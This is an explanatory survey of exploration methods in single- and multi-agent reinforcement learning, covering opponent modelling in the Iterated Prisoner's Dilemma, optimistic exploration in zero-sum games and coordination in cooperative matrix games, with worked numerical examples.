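# Coordinated exploration in multi-agent reinforcement learning, and why it was little studied

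## Exploration with one learner and with several

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns what to do by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards. At first the agent doesn't know which actions bring high rewards, and it can find out only by trying some of them. Exploration is choosing an action to gain information even though another action currently looks better. When several agents learn in the same environment, each one's actions change what the others experience, and two agents can easily spend their time learning the same thing. Exploration is coordinated when each agent's choice of what to try depends on what the others have tried or will try.

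### Learning from reward

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, picks an action, and receives a reward and a new state. A policy is a rule for picking actions. The agent tries to find a policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum of rewards from now on, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The task reward, which many papers call the extrinsic reward, is the reward that defines the agent's job.

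Many methods work by estimating values. The action value Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards. Q-learning, a standard method of this kind, starts from arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α ( r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

Here s′ is the new state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves toward the new evidence. For a single learner in a finite environment, the estimates converge to the correct values if α shrinks at a suitable rate and the agent keeps trying every action in every state, in principle infinitely often, which requires exploration.

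*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates the exploration–exploitation dilemma with a Mars rover that must bring samples back to its base. The rover can drive straight down a steep slope, which earns +10 half the time and −10, for a wrecked rover, the other half, for an average of 0. Or it can take a longer road, where each of the first two legs gives a reward of −1 and the rover sometimes gets stuck. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the road is worth 4.1. If the first trip down the slope happens to succeed, an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate so far will return to the slope until crashes lower that estimate. When it finally tries the road, it receives only a loss on the first leg. An agent that never stops exploring learns what the road is worth, but it keeps wrecking rovers on the slope for no benefit.

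### How a single learner explores

The simplest answer is to act at random now and then. An ε-greedy agent takes the action that looks best with probability 1 − ε and otherwise draws one at random from the whole set. With |A| actions, the best-looking one comes up with probability 1 − ε + ε/|A| and each of the others with probability ε/|A|. Designers usually lower ε as learning proceeds. Boltzmann exploration ties the randomness to the estimates:

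p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/τ)

The sum runs over all actions b, and the "temperature" τ sets the amount of randomness. If two actions have estimates of 1 and 2, the learner picks the worse one 27% of the time at τ = 1 and about once in 22,000 choices at τ = 0.1.

*A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) classes both methods as undirected, because the agent uses no record of what it has already explored. This is tolerable in a small environment with frequent rewards, but it works badly when the reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, because random behaviour rarely reaches it. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a chain of five states, two actions (left and right) and a reward at the far right. If an agent starts at the left end with just enough steps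 to get across, choosing actions by coin flip succeeds on average once in 16 attempts, and with twenty states the rate falls to once in 524,288.

Directed methods keep track of what the agent knows. Most of them rest on optimism under uncertainty: treat a poorly known option as if it were good, so that it gets a trial. The classic version, the upper confidence bound, comes from problems with a single state and several actions of unknown payoff. The agent picks the action with the largest

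Q(a) + √( −ln k / 2N(a) )

where N(a) is the number of times it has taken action a and k is a constant between 0 and 1. For rewards between 0 and 1, the true average lies above this bound with probability at most k. Setting k = 0.05 adds 0.61 to an action with four trials behind it and 0.12 to one with a hundred. An action can thus win because it is good or because the agent knows little about it, and in the latter case each further trial shrinks the advantage.

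Visit-count bonuses extend the idea to environments with many states. The agent receives an added reward, called a novelty reward, for reaching states it has seldom seen. Iqbal and Sha (2019), in *Coordinated Exploration via Intrinsic Rewards for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use 1/N^ζ, where N is the number of visits to the current cell of a map and ζ sets how quickly the bonus fades. They choose ζ = 0.7, so the novelty reward is 1 on the first visit, 0.20 on the tenth and 0.04 on the hundredth. The agent learns from the task reward plus some multiple of the novelty reward. Novelty rewards are one kind of intrinsic reward, which is any reward that the designer adds to the task to guide learning. Unlike random actions, novelty rewards can lead the agent across familiar ground to an unvisited corner, because value estimates pass backwards from state to state and the corner's novelty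 reward raises the value of the whole path to it.

Counting fails when the state is, say, a camera image, since no image ever comes up twice and N never gets past 1. Researchers have put several learned measures in its place. Pseudo-counts use a statistical model to estimate how often the agent has seen something similar. Another approach trains a model to predict the next state from the present state and action, and pays the agent the prediction error,

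‖ŝ′ − s′‖²

where ŝ′ is the predicted next state. (In practice the comparison is often between learned summaries of the two states and not the raw images.) Familiar places become predictable, and the reward for them dries up. The weakness is noise. A television showing static is never predictable, and an agent that earns its reward by being wrong may stay in front of it for good; Hao and colleagues treat this "noisy TV" as one of the standing problems of the field.

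Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced, asks for a different prediction. A neural network f with random, frozen weights turns each state into a vector of numbers. A second network f̂ trains on the states the agent visits to reproduce those numbers, and the novelty reward is the remaining error:

‖f̂(s) − f(s)‖²

The error is small for states similar to those the agent has often seen and large for other states. Because the target depends only on the current state, failing to predict a random event does not add to the error, but a screen that shows something new every time can still keep the error high.

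All of these score one state at a time. State entropy scores a whole policy. It is defined as −Σ d(s) ln d(s), where d(s) is the fraction of time the agent spends in state s. On a 100-cell map, an agent that never leaves one cell scores 0, and an agent that spends equal time in every cell scores the maximum, ln 100, or about 4.6.

### Several learners in one environment

The standard model with several agents is the Markov game, or stochastic game. It has a set of states, and at every step each agent picks an action. Together, these actions form the joint action. The current state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state, and each agent receives its own reward. In a running example from Albrecht and colleagues' book, three robots collect items on a grid, and each can move in four directions, pick something up or wait. That makes six actions per robot and 6³ = 216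 joint actions at every step. The joint state is the combination of the agents' individual states, such as their positions.

A decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP) models a team of agents that share one reward and each see only part of the state. The shared reward makes it hard to work out how much each agent contributed, a problem called credit assignment. A robot that stood idle while its teammate found the treasure receives the same reward as its teammate.

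In game theory, the usual notion of where learning might settle is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) describes a small game in which two agents each choose between two actions, and both receive 10 if their choices match and nothing if they differ. Both ways of matching are equilibria.

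Claus and Boutilier also distinguished two kinds of learner, a distinction the field still uses. An independent learner estimates the value of its own actions and ignores that others are learning. In the matching game it keeps two values, one for each action. A joint-action learner observes what its partner does and keeps a value for each of the four combinations of their actions. It also keeps a tally of the partner's past choices, because it must guess what the partner will do next before it can rank its own two actions.

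Independent learning is cheap, but it undermines the guarantee that Q-learning has for a single agent. From the first agent's side, the probability of moving from s to s′ after its action a₁ is

T₁(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ π₂(a₂ | s) T(s′ | s, a₁, a₂)

where π₂ is the second agent's policy, T stands for the fixed rules of the environment, and the sum runs over the second agent's actions. T never changes, but π₂ does, because the second agent is learning too. This is non-stationarity. In the matching game an action is worth 5 while the partner chooses at random and 10 once the partner has settled on the same action. A settled partner that still explores also distorts the estimate: with ε = 0.2 it plays its preferred action nine times in ten, and the agent measures a value of 9. (A later paper named this disturbance alter-exploration.)

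Training the whole team instead as a single learner that picks joint actions removes the instability but brings back the 216 actions. Hao and colleagues report that the most popular solution is centralised training with decentralised execution, in which agents share information while they learn and act on their own observations afterwards. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces the idea to planning methods for Dec-POMDPs. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a common arrangement in which each agent's policy takes only local input, while a "critic" that estimates values for training uses every agent's observations and actions. The critic is not needed after training. Most training takes place in simulators, where, as Iqbal and Sha point out, communication is easy. The scheme is particularly convenient for exploration, because agents explore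 during training, when they can still share where they have been.

### Three things to explore

Iqbal and Sha sort the earlier literature on multi-agent exploration by whether the agents explore another agent's strategy, the space of joint actions, or the space of states.

Even when the payoffs are common knowledge, a learner may still need to explore to find out another agent's strategy. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect, and the strategy "tit for tat" copies the opponent's last move. A learner that has always cooperated cannot tell tit for tat from a player that always cooperates. It can distinguish them only by defecting, and tit for tat then defects in the next round, which lowers the learner's payoff. Even an opponent that never randomises and reacts only to the previous round may be following any of 32 strategies, because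 there are two possible opening moves and 16 ways to assign one of two replies to each of the four possible outcomes of a round.

Joint actions pose a different problem, since agents may not know the payoff of a combination even when they know each other's habits. In the Stag Hunt, for example, two hunters get 4 each if both go after the stag and 2 each if both hunt hares. If only one goes after the stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 3. Suppose both have settled on hares and explore with ε = 0.1. Each tries the stag one round in 20, so they try it together one round in 400. Trying the stag pays a hunter 0.2 on average, against 2.05 for hunting hares. A hunter who tries the stag alone always gets 0, so the two can discover its higher payoff only by trying it in the same round.

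If n agents have k actions each, they have kⁿ joint actions to try. Albrecht and colleagues compared central and independent Q-learning on an 11-by-11 grid with two robots and two items, one of which both robots had to lift together. The central learner had 36 joint actions to explore in each state, while each independent learner had only six actions. Both methods learned the same optimal 13-step plan, but the independent learners found it sooner. In that task, at least, the benefit of having fewer actions to explore outweighed the harm from non-stationarity.

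The third unknown is the environment, meaning which states exist, how to reach them and where the reward is. A repeated matrix game such as the Stag Hunt has only one state, so this unknown doesn't arise. It is nearly the whole problem when agents search a large empty building, because one agent's steps hardly affect another's and there is no opponent to figure out.

The size of the problem depends on what one counts. Suppose n agents move around a grid of 100 cells and can share a cell.

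| Agents | Agent–cell pairs | Joint positions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 300 | 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 400 | 100,000,000 |

The middle column grows as 100n and the last as 100ⁿ. Four agents that each reached a new cell at every step would need 25 steps for at least one of them to have seen each cell, and 100 steps for all of them to have seen every cell. They would need at least 100 million steps to pass through every joint position.

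Which figure matters depends on the task. In search and rescue, an example from Iqbal and Sha, it is enough for at least one agent to look in each place. Hao and colleagues describe a task where that is not enough. A door between two rooms stays open only while an agent stands on one of two switches, and the reward comes when both agents are through. The agents have to discover a particular combination of positions, and they could separately visit every cell they can reach without finding it.

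### Two agents, one room

The obvious way to make a team explore is to give each agent a novelty reward that works for a single agent. According to *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026), early team methods adapted pseudo-counts, prediction errors and network distillation from single-agent work. Hao and colleagues use an example with two agents and two rooms to explain what can go wrong. Once each agent has searched a different room, the team has seen both. But each agent tracks only its own visits, so it treats the other room as new and searches it again.

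In a slightly larger example, two agents face four unexplored rooms, A to D. In each round, each agent searches one room and receives a novelty reward of 1/N^0.7, where N is the number of its own visits to that room, including the current one. The reward is 1 for a first visit and 0.62 for a second, so each agent prefers rooms it has not yet visited. When several rooms tie, both agents choose the one nearest the entrance. Both therefore search A in the first round and B in the second, and each receives the full reward of 1 both times. After four searches, they know only two rooms between them. Half the searches were redundant exploration, in which several agents collect samples to learn what one of them could have learned for all.

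If the agents break ties at random, they do better by luck. Each sees two of the four rooms, and both miss any given room with probability 1/4, so the team knows three rooms on average. If they also pool their counts, so that N includes the teammate's visits, the average rises to about 3.3, because in the second round neither agent returns to a room the other has searched. The average stays below four because two agents choosing at the same moment can still pick the same new room. Pooling changes nothing under the nearest-room rule, since the agents still search A together and then B together. To be sure of searching all four rooms in two rounds, the agents must also agree on who searches which rooms.

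The example assumes that one agent's discovery helps the other, which is true if they share what they learn during training. It also assumes that the agents should spread out, but Iqbal and Sha note that this may not suit the task, for instance where travelling in a group is safer. Still, *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) describes redundant exploration as a frequent result of giving each agent intrinsic rewards separately.

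In 2019 Iqbal and Sha wrote that relatively little work had been done on exploration in multi-agent learning, and that the earlier studies they knew of had not addressed how several agents could coordinate their exploration of a large state space. Were they right about the previous two decades, and if so, why had researchers studied the problem so little? How much of the gap remains at the end of 2026?

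## From 1996: exploring an opponent's strategy

In *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents* (1996), Carmel and Markovitch, two computer scientists at the Technion in Haifa, treated the interaction between two agents as a repeated game in which each tries to maximize its expected sum of rewards. How well an agent can do depends mostly on how the other behaves, so they had the agent build a model of its opponent from past play and plan against that model. In 1997 they added exploration, because an agent cannot learn from past play how its opponent would respond to a move the agent has never made. For example, an agent that has always cooperated with a tit-for-tat player cannot tell it from one that cooperates no matter what.

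### The opponent as a small machine

Carmel and Markovitch assumed that the opponent is a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state fixes the machine's next move, and the other player's move determines which state it enters next. Tit for tat has two states, cooperate and defect, and enters the one that matches the other player's last move. A player that always cooperates has a single state. Larger automata can follow more complex rules, such as cooperating until the other player has defected three times in a row.

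Suppose the agent already has such a model. It then needs a best response, the strategy that brings the highest return against that opponent. Since the automaton's replies follow fixed rules, this is a problem for a single learner, with the automaton's internal state in the role of the environment's state. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each player 3 when both cooperate and 2 when both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the player it exploits gets 1. Let C be the state in which tit for tat is about to cooperate, D the state in which it is about to defect, and V the highest return available from each. With a discount factor of 0.9,

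V(C) = max( 3 + 0.9 V(C), 4 + 0.9 V(D) )

V(D) = max( 1 + 0.9 V(C), 2 + 0.9 V(D) )

In each line the first option is to cooperate and the second is to defect. The solution is V(C) = 30 and V(D) = 28. From C, defecting returns 4 + 0.9 × 28 = 29.2, slightly less than the 30 from steady cooperation, so the best response to tit for tat is to cooperate in every round. The best response to a player that always cooperates is to defect in every round, which returns 40.

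Carmel and Markovitch's algorithm infers the automaton from the opponent's replies to the agent's moves, with no teacher to label the examples. At about the same time, Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem looked for ways to solve the same problem in polynomial time in *Learn Your Opponent's Strategy (in Polynomial Time)!*. Polynomial time means that the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

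However, no method of inference can fill gaps in the record, and further rounds of mutual cooperation do not show how the opponent answers a defection. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) therefore added an exploration strategy to the model-based learner, so that the agent sometimes makes a move to learn from the reply. They tested the combination in this repeated game, usually called the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model-based agent did better than both non-adaptive agents and reinforcement learners, and exploration significantly improved its results. Carmel and Markovitch (1998) reported the same advantage over both kinds of rival in a longer account, *Model-based learning of interaction strategies in multi-agent systems*. All of this evidence comes from a game with two players and two moves. It supports the idea that a deliberate test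 can be worthwhile, but it does not show how well the method would work with a large set of moves.

This work fits only loosely under competitive games, where later papers, including Iqbal and Sha's, place it. With the payoffs above, the two players together collect 6 in a round when both cooperate, 5 when one defects and 4 when both defect. Their interests partly align and partly conflict, which makes this a mixed-motive game. This matters for exploration because a player who tests how much defection the other will tolerate can lose cooperation that was worth having. That risk doesn't exist in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate.

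### What a test is worth

An agent that explores must still decide when a test is worth its price. Carmel and Markovitch (1998), in *How to explore your opponent's strategy (almost) optimally*, replaced the single model with a "mixed" one, a probability distribution over several models that fit the opponent's past behaviour. The agent looks ahead and values each action by its long-run contribution to two things, the expected reward and the agent's knowledge of the opponent. They gave an efficient algorithm that finds an almost optimal exploration strategy for a given mixed model, and a way of learning the mixed model itself. In the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma the lookahead method did better than the other exploration methods they tried. (Bayesian methods for cooperative games later valued actions in much the same way.)

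A small calculation makes the idea concrete. After a long run of mutual cooperation, say the agent gives probability 0.9 to tit for tat and 0.1 to a player that always cooperates. An agent that planned only against the likelier model would cooperate for good and collect 30. Suppose instead that it defects once, cooperates in the next round while it waits to see the reply, and then plays the best response to whichever opponent it has found. Against tit for tat its rewards are 4, 1 and then 3 in every round, for a return of 29.2. Against the unconditional cooperator they are 4, 3 and then 4 in every round, for 39.1. The average is

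0.9 × 29.2 + 0.1 × 39.1 = 30.19

which is slightly more than 30. The test pays as soon as the chance of an unconditional cooperator exceeds about 8%. The calculation needs no separate bonus for knowledge. What the agent learns has value because it will play differently afterwards, and the lookahead already includes that later play.

### A test that cannot be undone

How much a learner can lose by testing an opponent depends heavily on the opponent's strategy. *Online Multiagent Learning against Memory Bounded Adversaries* (Chakraborty and Stone, 2008), the source of the payoffs above, gives the example of an opponent known as grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects forever. Before that defection, it behaves exactly like a player that always cooperates. The learner must defect to tell the two apart, and if the opponent is grim trigger, the learner can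 never again earn the 3 per round it earned before.

With the discount factor of 0.9, a test against grim trigger brings 4 once and 2 in every later round, a return of 22 instead of 30. Against the unconditional cooperator, a learner that starts to defect and never stops collects 40. If p is the probability of the unconditional cooperator, the test is worth making when

40p + 22(1 − p) > 30

that is, when p is above 4/9, or about 44%. The same learner needed only 8% when the alternative was tit for tat. And random exploration ignores such sums altogether. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 that prefers to cooperate defects by accident once in twenty rounds on average, so it will set off grim trigger sooner or later, whatever its estimates are.

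Even a learner that calculates correctly will sometimes do worse because it tested its opponent. Chakraborty and Stone concluded that no learner can play optimally against both opponents unless it can erase the history and start again.

### Opponents that forget

Their own method applies to opponents with bounded memory, which choose each move by looking at no more than the last k joint actions. The learner can treat those k joint actions as the state of an environment. Each round adds the newest joint action and drops the oldest, so the opponent's strategy determines which state follows each of the learner's moves. Learning against the opponent is then a single-agent problem again, though it can be a large one. The Prisoner's Dilemma has four joint actions, so there are 4 possible histories for k = 1, 1,024 for k = 5 and more than a million for k = 10.

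The algorithm, LoE-AIM (for "Learn or Exploit", with AIM standing for the adversary-induced Markov decision process just described), explores by optimism. When the learner hasn't yet seen how the opponent reacts to a history, it assumes the reaction that would be best for the learner. It then computes the best policy under that assumption, which leads it toward histories it hasn't seen. R-max, an algorithm for a single learner, treats poorly known states the same way. If the opponent never randomises, one visit to a history is enough to learn the opponent's reply. If the opponent does randomise, the learner tracks how often each reply occurs, and replans when an estimated probability has moved by more than 0.1 after at least 20 visits.

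Against grim trigger, this optimism can leave the learner permanently worse off. Suppose k = 1 and the learner starts after one round of mutual cooperation. It doesn't know how the opponent reacts to such a round, so it assumes that the opponent will cooperate, and defects. The opponent does cooperate, and the learner gets 4. It then defects twice more, hoping the opponent will tolerate it, and gets 2 each time. Next it tries cooperating, to see whether that restores mutual cooperation, and gets 1. One round later it has seen the reply to all four possible histories. It now knows the opponent's whole strategy, and that steady cooperation would have earned 3 per round, but it can do no better than defect forever for 2.

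Chakraborty and Stone prove that if play continues forever, the learner either keeps discovering new parts of the opponent's strategy or settles on the best policy for the part it has learned. If the opponent's strategy always leaves a way to get from any history to any other, the learner ends up with the true best response. Grim trigger doesn't meet this condition, because after one defection the players can never both cooperate again.

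Chakraborty and Stone tested LoE-AIM against opponents that do forgive. One of them, Godfather, offers to cooperate and punishes a refusal by defecting. A strict version cooperates only if the learner cooperated in all of the last k rounds, while a lenient version requires only one. Against the lenient version, a learner given the rule can cooperate in one of every k rounds and defect in the others, for an average payoff of 3.75 per round when k = 4. They report that in most cases LoE-AIM found the optimal policy without being told which opponent it faced.

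How much an agent loses by running the same test depends on its opponent. In each case compared here, the agent has been cooperating, defects once, and then plays as well as that opponent allows.

| Opponent | Agent's rewards from the test on | Compared with 3 in every round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 4, 4, 4, 4, … | gains 1 in every round |
| Tit for tat | 4, 1, 3, 3, … | loses 1 in total |
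| Strict Godfather, k = 4 | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, … | loses 7 in total |
| Grim trigger | 4, 2, 2, 2, … | gains 1 once, then loses 1 in every round |

To make the strict Godfather forgive, the learner must cooperate for four rounds while the Godfather defects, until the offending move drops out of the Godfather's memory.

In some situations, a learner can start over, which it can't do within a single game. Chakraborty and Stone give the example of an online auction, where a seller repeatedly faces a pool of similar bidders and each new sale begins with a clean history. They extended the algorithm to store a model of each kind of opponent, recognise that kind when it returns and carry on from the stored model. A learner that ruins one game against grim trigger can then cooperate throughout the next.

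Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, then let the agent work out the length of the opponent's memory, K, given only an upper limit Kmax. The agent keeps one model for each possible length and compares models of neighbouring lengths. Suppose an opponent remembers one round and chooses between moves a and b, playing a with probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.7 depending on which of the four joint actions came before. A model without memory predicts the same probability after every history, so it must be wrong by at least 0.25 for at least one of the four. A model with a memory of two rounds makes the same predictions as the one-round model, apart from sampling noise. The agent therefore picks the shortest memory beyond which longer ones change the predictions by no more than noise could explain.

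How long this takes depends on the gap between the models, which Chakraborty and Stone write as ψ. They prove that the agent very probably has the right length once it has visited every history of length K

(8/ψ²) ln(4/ρ)

times, where ρ is a small probability of error in each comparison. In the example ψ is 0.25. With ρ = 0.01 the formula gives 767 visits to each of the four histories, or more than 3,000 rounds in all, and with Kmax = 3 the total chance of a mistake is at most 5%. The bound is a sufficient number and the agent may well succeed earlier. It is still an improvement on the closest earlier algorithm, which had to visit all histories of the maximum length. For an opponent with K = 1 and a limit of 5, that would mean 1,024 histories instead of 4.

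The resulting algorithm, CMLeS, has three guarantees. When all players use it, they converge to a Nash equilibrium. Against an opponent with a memory of at most Kmax, it very probably comes close to the best response in a manageable number of steps. Against nearly any other opponent, it falls back on the maximin strategy, which secures the highest payoff an agent can guarantee whatever the others do. The exception is an opponent that knows the algorithm's decision rule exactly and plans to fool it. Chakraborty and Stone obtained the second guarantee partly by excluding all opponents, such as grim trigger, against which an early exploratory move could put the best outcome permanently out of reach. The theory therefore doesn't address whether an agent should risk such a move.

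The number of rounds needed to learn an opponent's behaviour remained a practical obstacle. *Automated Planning in Repeated Adversarial Games* (2012), which deals with unknown opponents in games where the players' payoffs always add up to the same amount, describes that number as unacceptable in many settings. To reduce it, the paper combines a learned model with reward shaping, which adds rewards that steer the learner toward promising actions. Neural networks later replaced tables and could represent opponents in much larger games, but how to explore those opponents remained an open question. *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) trains a network to predict opponents' behaviour implicitly while it learns a policy, and lists the balance between exploring and exploiting opponents as future work.

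### Zero-sum games with many states

In larger games, the environment also makes exploration difficult. *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examines Pommerman, a game in which several agents lay bombs in a maze, and finds random exploration "typically futile". Learning improved significantly once a separate reasoning module ruled out moves that were certain to kill the agent.

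Much of the work on such games uses self-play, in which one program learns by playing both sides, so the opponent's strategy is known. The program still has to explore the game's payoffs and how its states follow one another. The aim is a strategy that holds up against any later opponent. The usual measure is exploitability, the amount that an opponent with full knowledge of the strategy could win against it. When neither player's strategy can be exploited, the two strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

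Optimism seemed a natural choice here too. In 2020 Bai and Jin proved that an optimistic learner finds a near-equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the numbers of states and actions. A year later Loftin, Saha and colleagues, in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, examined how such a learner uses its samples. In Bai and Jin's method each player is optimistic about its own payoff. Both players therefore expect to do well in unfamiliar parts of the game and help each other reach them, even though they cannot both be right in a zero-sum game.

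Loftin and colleagues use a zero-sum game related to the Prisoner's Dilemma to illustrate the problem. The entries are the row player's payoffs, and the column player's payoffs are their negatives.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | x | −0.5 |
| **Row defects** | 0.5 | 0 |

The learner has tried every combination except joint cooperation, so it knows only that x lies between −1 and 1. The optimistic method assumes that joint cooperation gives both players a payoff of 1. That would make it an equilibrium, since a player who defected would get only 0.5, so the learner may try it. But the trial is unnecessary, because joint defection is the only equilibrium whatever the value of x. The row player would keep cooperating only if x were at least 0.5, and the column player only if −x were at least 0.5, so at least one of them would always rather defect.

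One wasted sample does no harm, but a large game may contain whole regions where samples are wasted. Loftin and colleagues describe a "decoy task game", in which one player picks a task from a list and tries to complete it. For every task but one, the opponent may immediately end the game in a tie. A sensible opponent would always do so if the player could otherwise win, so learning to complete those tasks is useless. The optimistic learner still works through them because, until it has solved a task, it treats the solution as one that could benefit both players.

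Their remedy keeps each player optimistic but changes the opponent it is optimistic against. For every combination of moves, the learner holds an upper and a lower bound on the first player's return. In Bai and Jin's method, the first player uses the upper bounds, the second uses the lower bounds, and the learner looks for an equilibrium between these two incompatible estimates of the game. In the new method, Strategic ULCB (for upper and lower confidence bounds), the first player treats the upper bounds as true and picks the strategy that guarantees the highest return against the strongest possible opponent. The second player does the same with the lower bounds.

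In the small game above, the first player sets x = 1. Cooperating could still leave it with −0.5, while defecting guarantees at least 0, so it defects. The second player sets x = −1. It could lose 0.5 by cooperating but nothing by defecting, so it also defects, and neither player wastes a sample on x.

Loftin and colleagues call a learner strategically efficient if each of its exploratory strategies is part of an equilibrium in at least one game that still fits the data. They prove that Strategic ULCB has this property when each joint action fully determines the next state, but only approximately when the next state depends partly on chance. Strategic ULCB may leave much of the game unexplored, and its exploratory strategies can stay exploitable forever, so it keeps a second, cautious pair of strategies for actual use. The total exploitability of that pair, averaged over K training games,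 shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, which gives the method the same kind of worst-case guarantee as its optimistic predecessor.

For the experiments, they made every task in the decoy game hard to complete by luck. Each was a 20-by-20 grid in which the player moves down one row at a time and reaches the goal only by going right 19 times in succession. They ran the game with 10, 30 and 50 decoys. The optimistic methods needed more samples roughly in proportion to the number of decoys. The strategic methods needed only slightly more with 50 decoys than with 10, and solved the 50-decoy game faster than the optimistic methods solved the 10-decoy one.

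A game full of decoys is the best case for a method that avoids them, so a more telling test used games with random payoffs and no deliberately useless regions. The two players took turns, making five or six moves in total with five or six options each time. A game of five moves with six options has 7,776 possible endings. Strategic ULCB still had a clear advantage over its optimistic counterpart. A simpler variant based on Q-learning beat both its own counterpart and a pair of independent learners, with a large margin in the six-move games. Alpha–beta pruning, a standard technique in programs for chess and similar games, saves effort in a related way, by skipping positions that a good opponent would never allow. Unlike Strategic ULCB, it requires known rules and players who move in turn.

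### Exploring first and playing later

Martin and Sandholm (2020), in *Efficient exploration of zero-sum stochastic games*, had approached the same question from another side. They gave the program a fixed number of practice games in which it controls both players and rewards don't count. After that it must name a strategy, which they judge by its exploitability. The literature on single learners calls this pure exploration. It suits cases where a simulator is available but slow or expensive to run, and Martin and Sandholm mention war games, financial trading and video games. (Sandholm had an earlier connection with the subject. In 1996 he and Robert Crites studied reinforcement learning in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, including the role of exploration in it.)

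The program holds a probability distribution over the games it might be playing. Martin and Sandholm compared several ways of choosing the next joint action:

- at random, or by taking whichever joint action it has tried least;
- greedily, by playing what currently looks like the equilibrium, with or without a 10% share of random choices;
- by Thompson sampling, which draws one game from the distribution, solves it and plays its equilibrium;
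- by two forms of optimism, UCB1 and Bayes-UCB, in which each player picks the strategy with the highest plausible value against an opponent that replies as well as it can.

They tested these methods on randomly generated games with ten actions for one player and two for the other, first with a single state and then with ten. The greedy method started well but got stuck on a strategy that an opponent could still exploit, and all the other methods eventually overtook it. Making some choices at random fixed this, and UCB1 did better still. Thompson sampling and Bayes-UCB were clearly the best. Choosing the least-tried joint action did about as well as choosing at random, which matters because many novelty rewards are based on visit counts. Trying all the joint actions equally often helped little when most of them did not affect the equilibrium.

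This fits what Loftin and colleagues found. A Thompson sampler that knows the game is zero-sum would never try joint cooperation in their dilemma, because joint defection is the only equilibrium of every game it could draw. Bayes-UCB includes the opponent's best reply in each player's optimistic estimates, much as Strategic ULCB does. In both studies, the successful methods sample near strategies that good players might use. Both studies cover only two-player games small enough to represent in a table. For larger games, Martin and Sandholm proposed an ensemble of neural networks, each representing one possible game. Loftin and colleagues also left neural networks, additional players and hidden information to future work.

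*Efficient Model-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Via Optimistic Equilibrium Computation* (Sessa, Kamgarpour and Krause, 2022) applied optimism to general-sum games, in which the players' interests may partly coincide. Its algorithm learns a model of how the environment changes, and uses confidence intervals around that model to balance learning about the environment against playing well in it.

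Researchers also still study the older problem of one agent acting among unfamiliar others. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), on counter-strategies for large games with hidden information, cites Carmel and Markovitch's 1996 paper. In *Single-Agent Planning in a Multi-Agent System*, Zhu and Lin (2025) compared planners for a single agent that must find its route in a system of up to 50 agents. A simple special case of their general scheme, which they call a safe-agent, performed well enough in most of the scenarios. This suggests that a detailed model of the other agents may not always be worth the effort of acquiring it.

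From Carmel and Markovitch to Zhu and Lin, the explorer is usually a single agent. Where there are two, as in self-play, they have opposed aims. In self-play, one program chooses both players' moves and pools everything they observe, so their exploration is coordinated in a literal sense. But both players are always in the same state of the same game, so they can't split up to explore different states. The lesson about optimism doesn't carry over to a team either. A zero-sum learner can safely ignore any state that the players reach only by helping each other, but a team may need to find such a state. For example, two robots may need to get one of them through a door that stays open only while the other stands on a switch.

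## From 1998: exploring together in small cooperative games

Agents that share one reward have no reason to exploit each other, but they can still miss the best outcome, because an action may yield a high reward only if a teammate takes the matching action in the same round. In 1998 Claus and Boutilier studied this problem in repeated games with a single state, where two agents receive identical payoffs but don't know at first what the payoffs are.

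Learning went smoothly in the matching game, which pays 10 when the two agents' choices agree and nothing otherwise. Both agents used Boltzmann exploration with a falling temperature. Independent learners quickly settled on one of the two ways of matching, reaching each in about half the trials. Joint-action learners did only slightly better, despite their extra information. A joint-action learner ranks its own actions by averaging the values of the joint actions over what it expects its partner to do, which gives nearly the same number that an independent learner estimates directly.

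### Where averages mislead

The penalty game gives each agent three actions. Agent A picks a column, agent B picks a row, and k is a negative number.

| | A plays a0 | A plays a1 | A plays a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B plays b0** | 10 | 0 | k |
| **B plays b1** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **B plays b2** | k | 0 | 10 |

The agents do best if they meet in one of the corners worth 10, but if they aim for different corners they get k. Suppose k = −100. At the start both agents act more or less at random, so a0 earns A an average of

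(10 + 0 − 100)/3 = −30

and a2 earns the same, while the safe action a1 averages (0 + 2 + 0)/3 = 2/3. The numbers for B are identical. Both agents therefore turn to the middle action and stay there, since an agent that moves away by itself gets 0 instead of 2.

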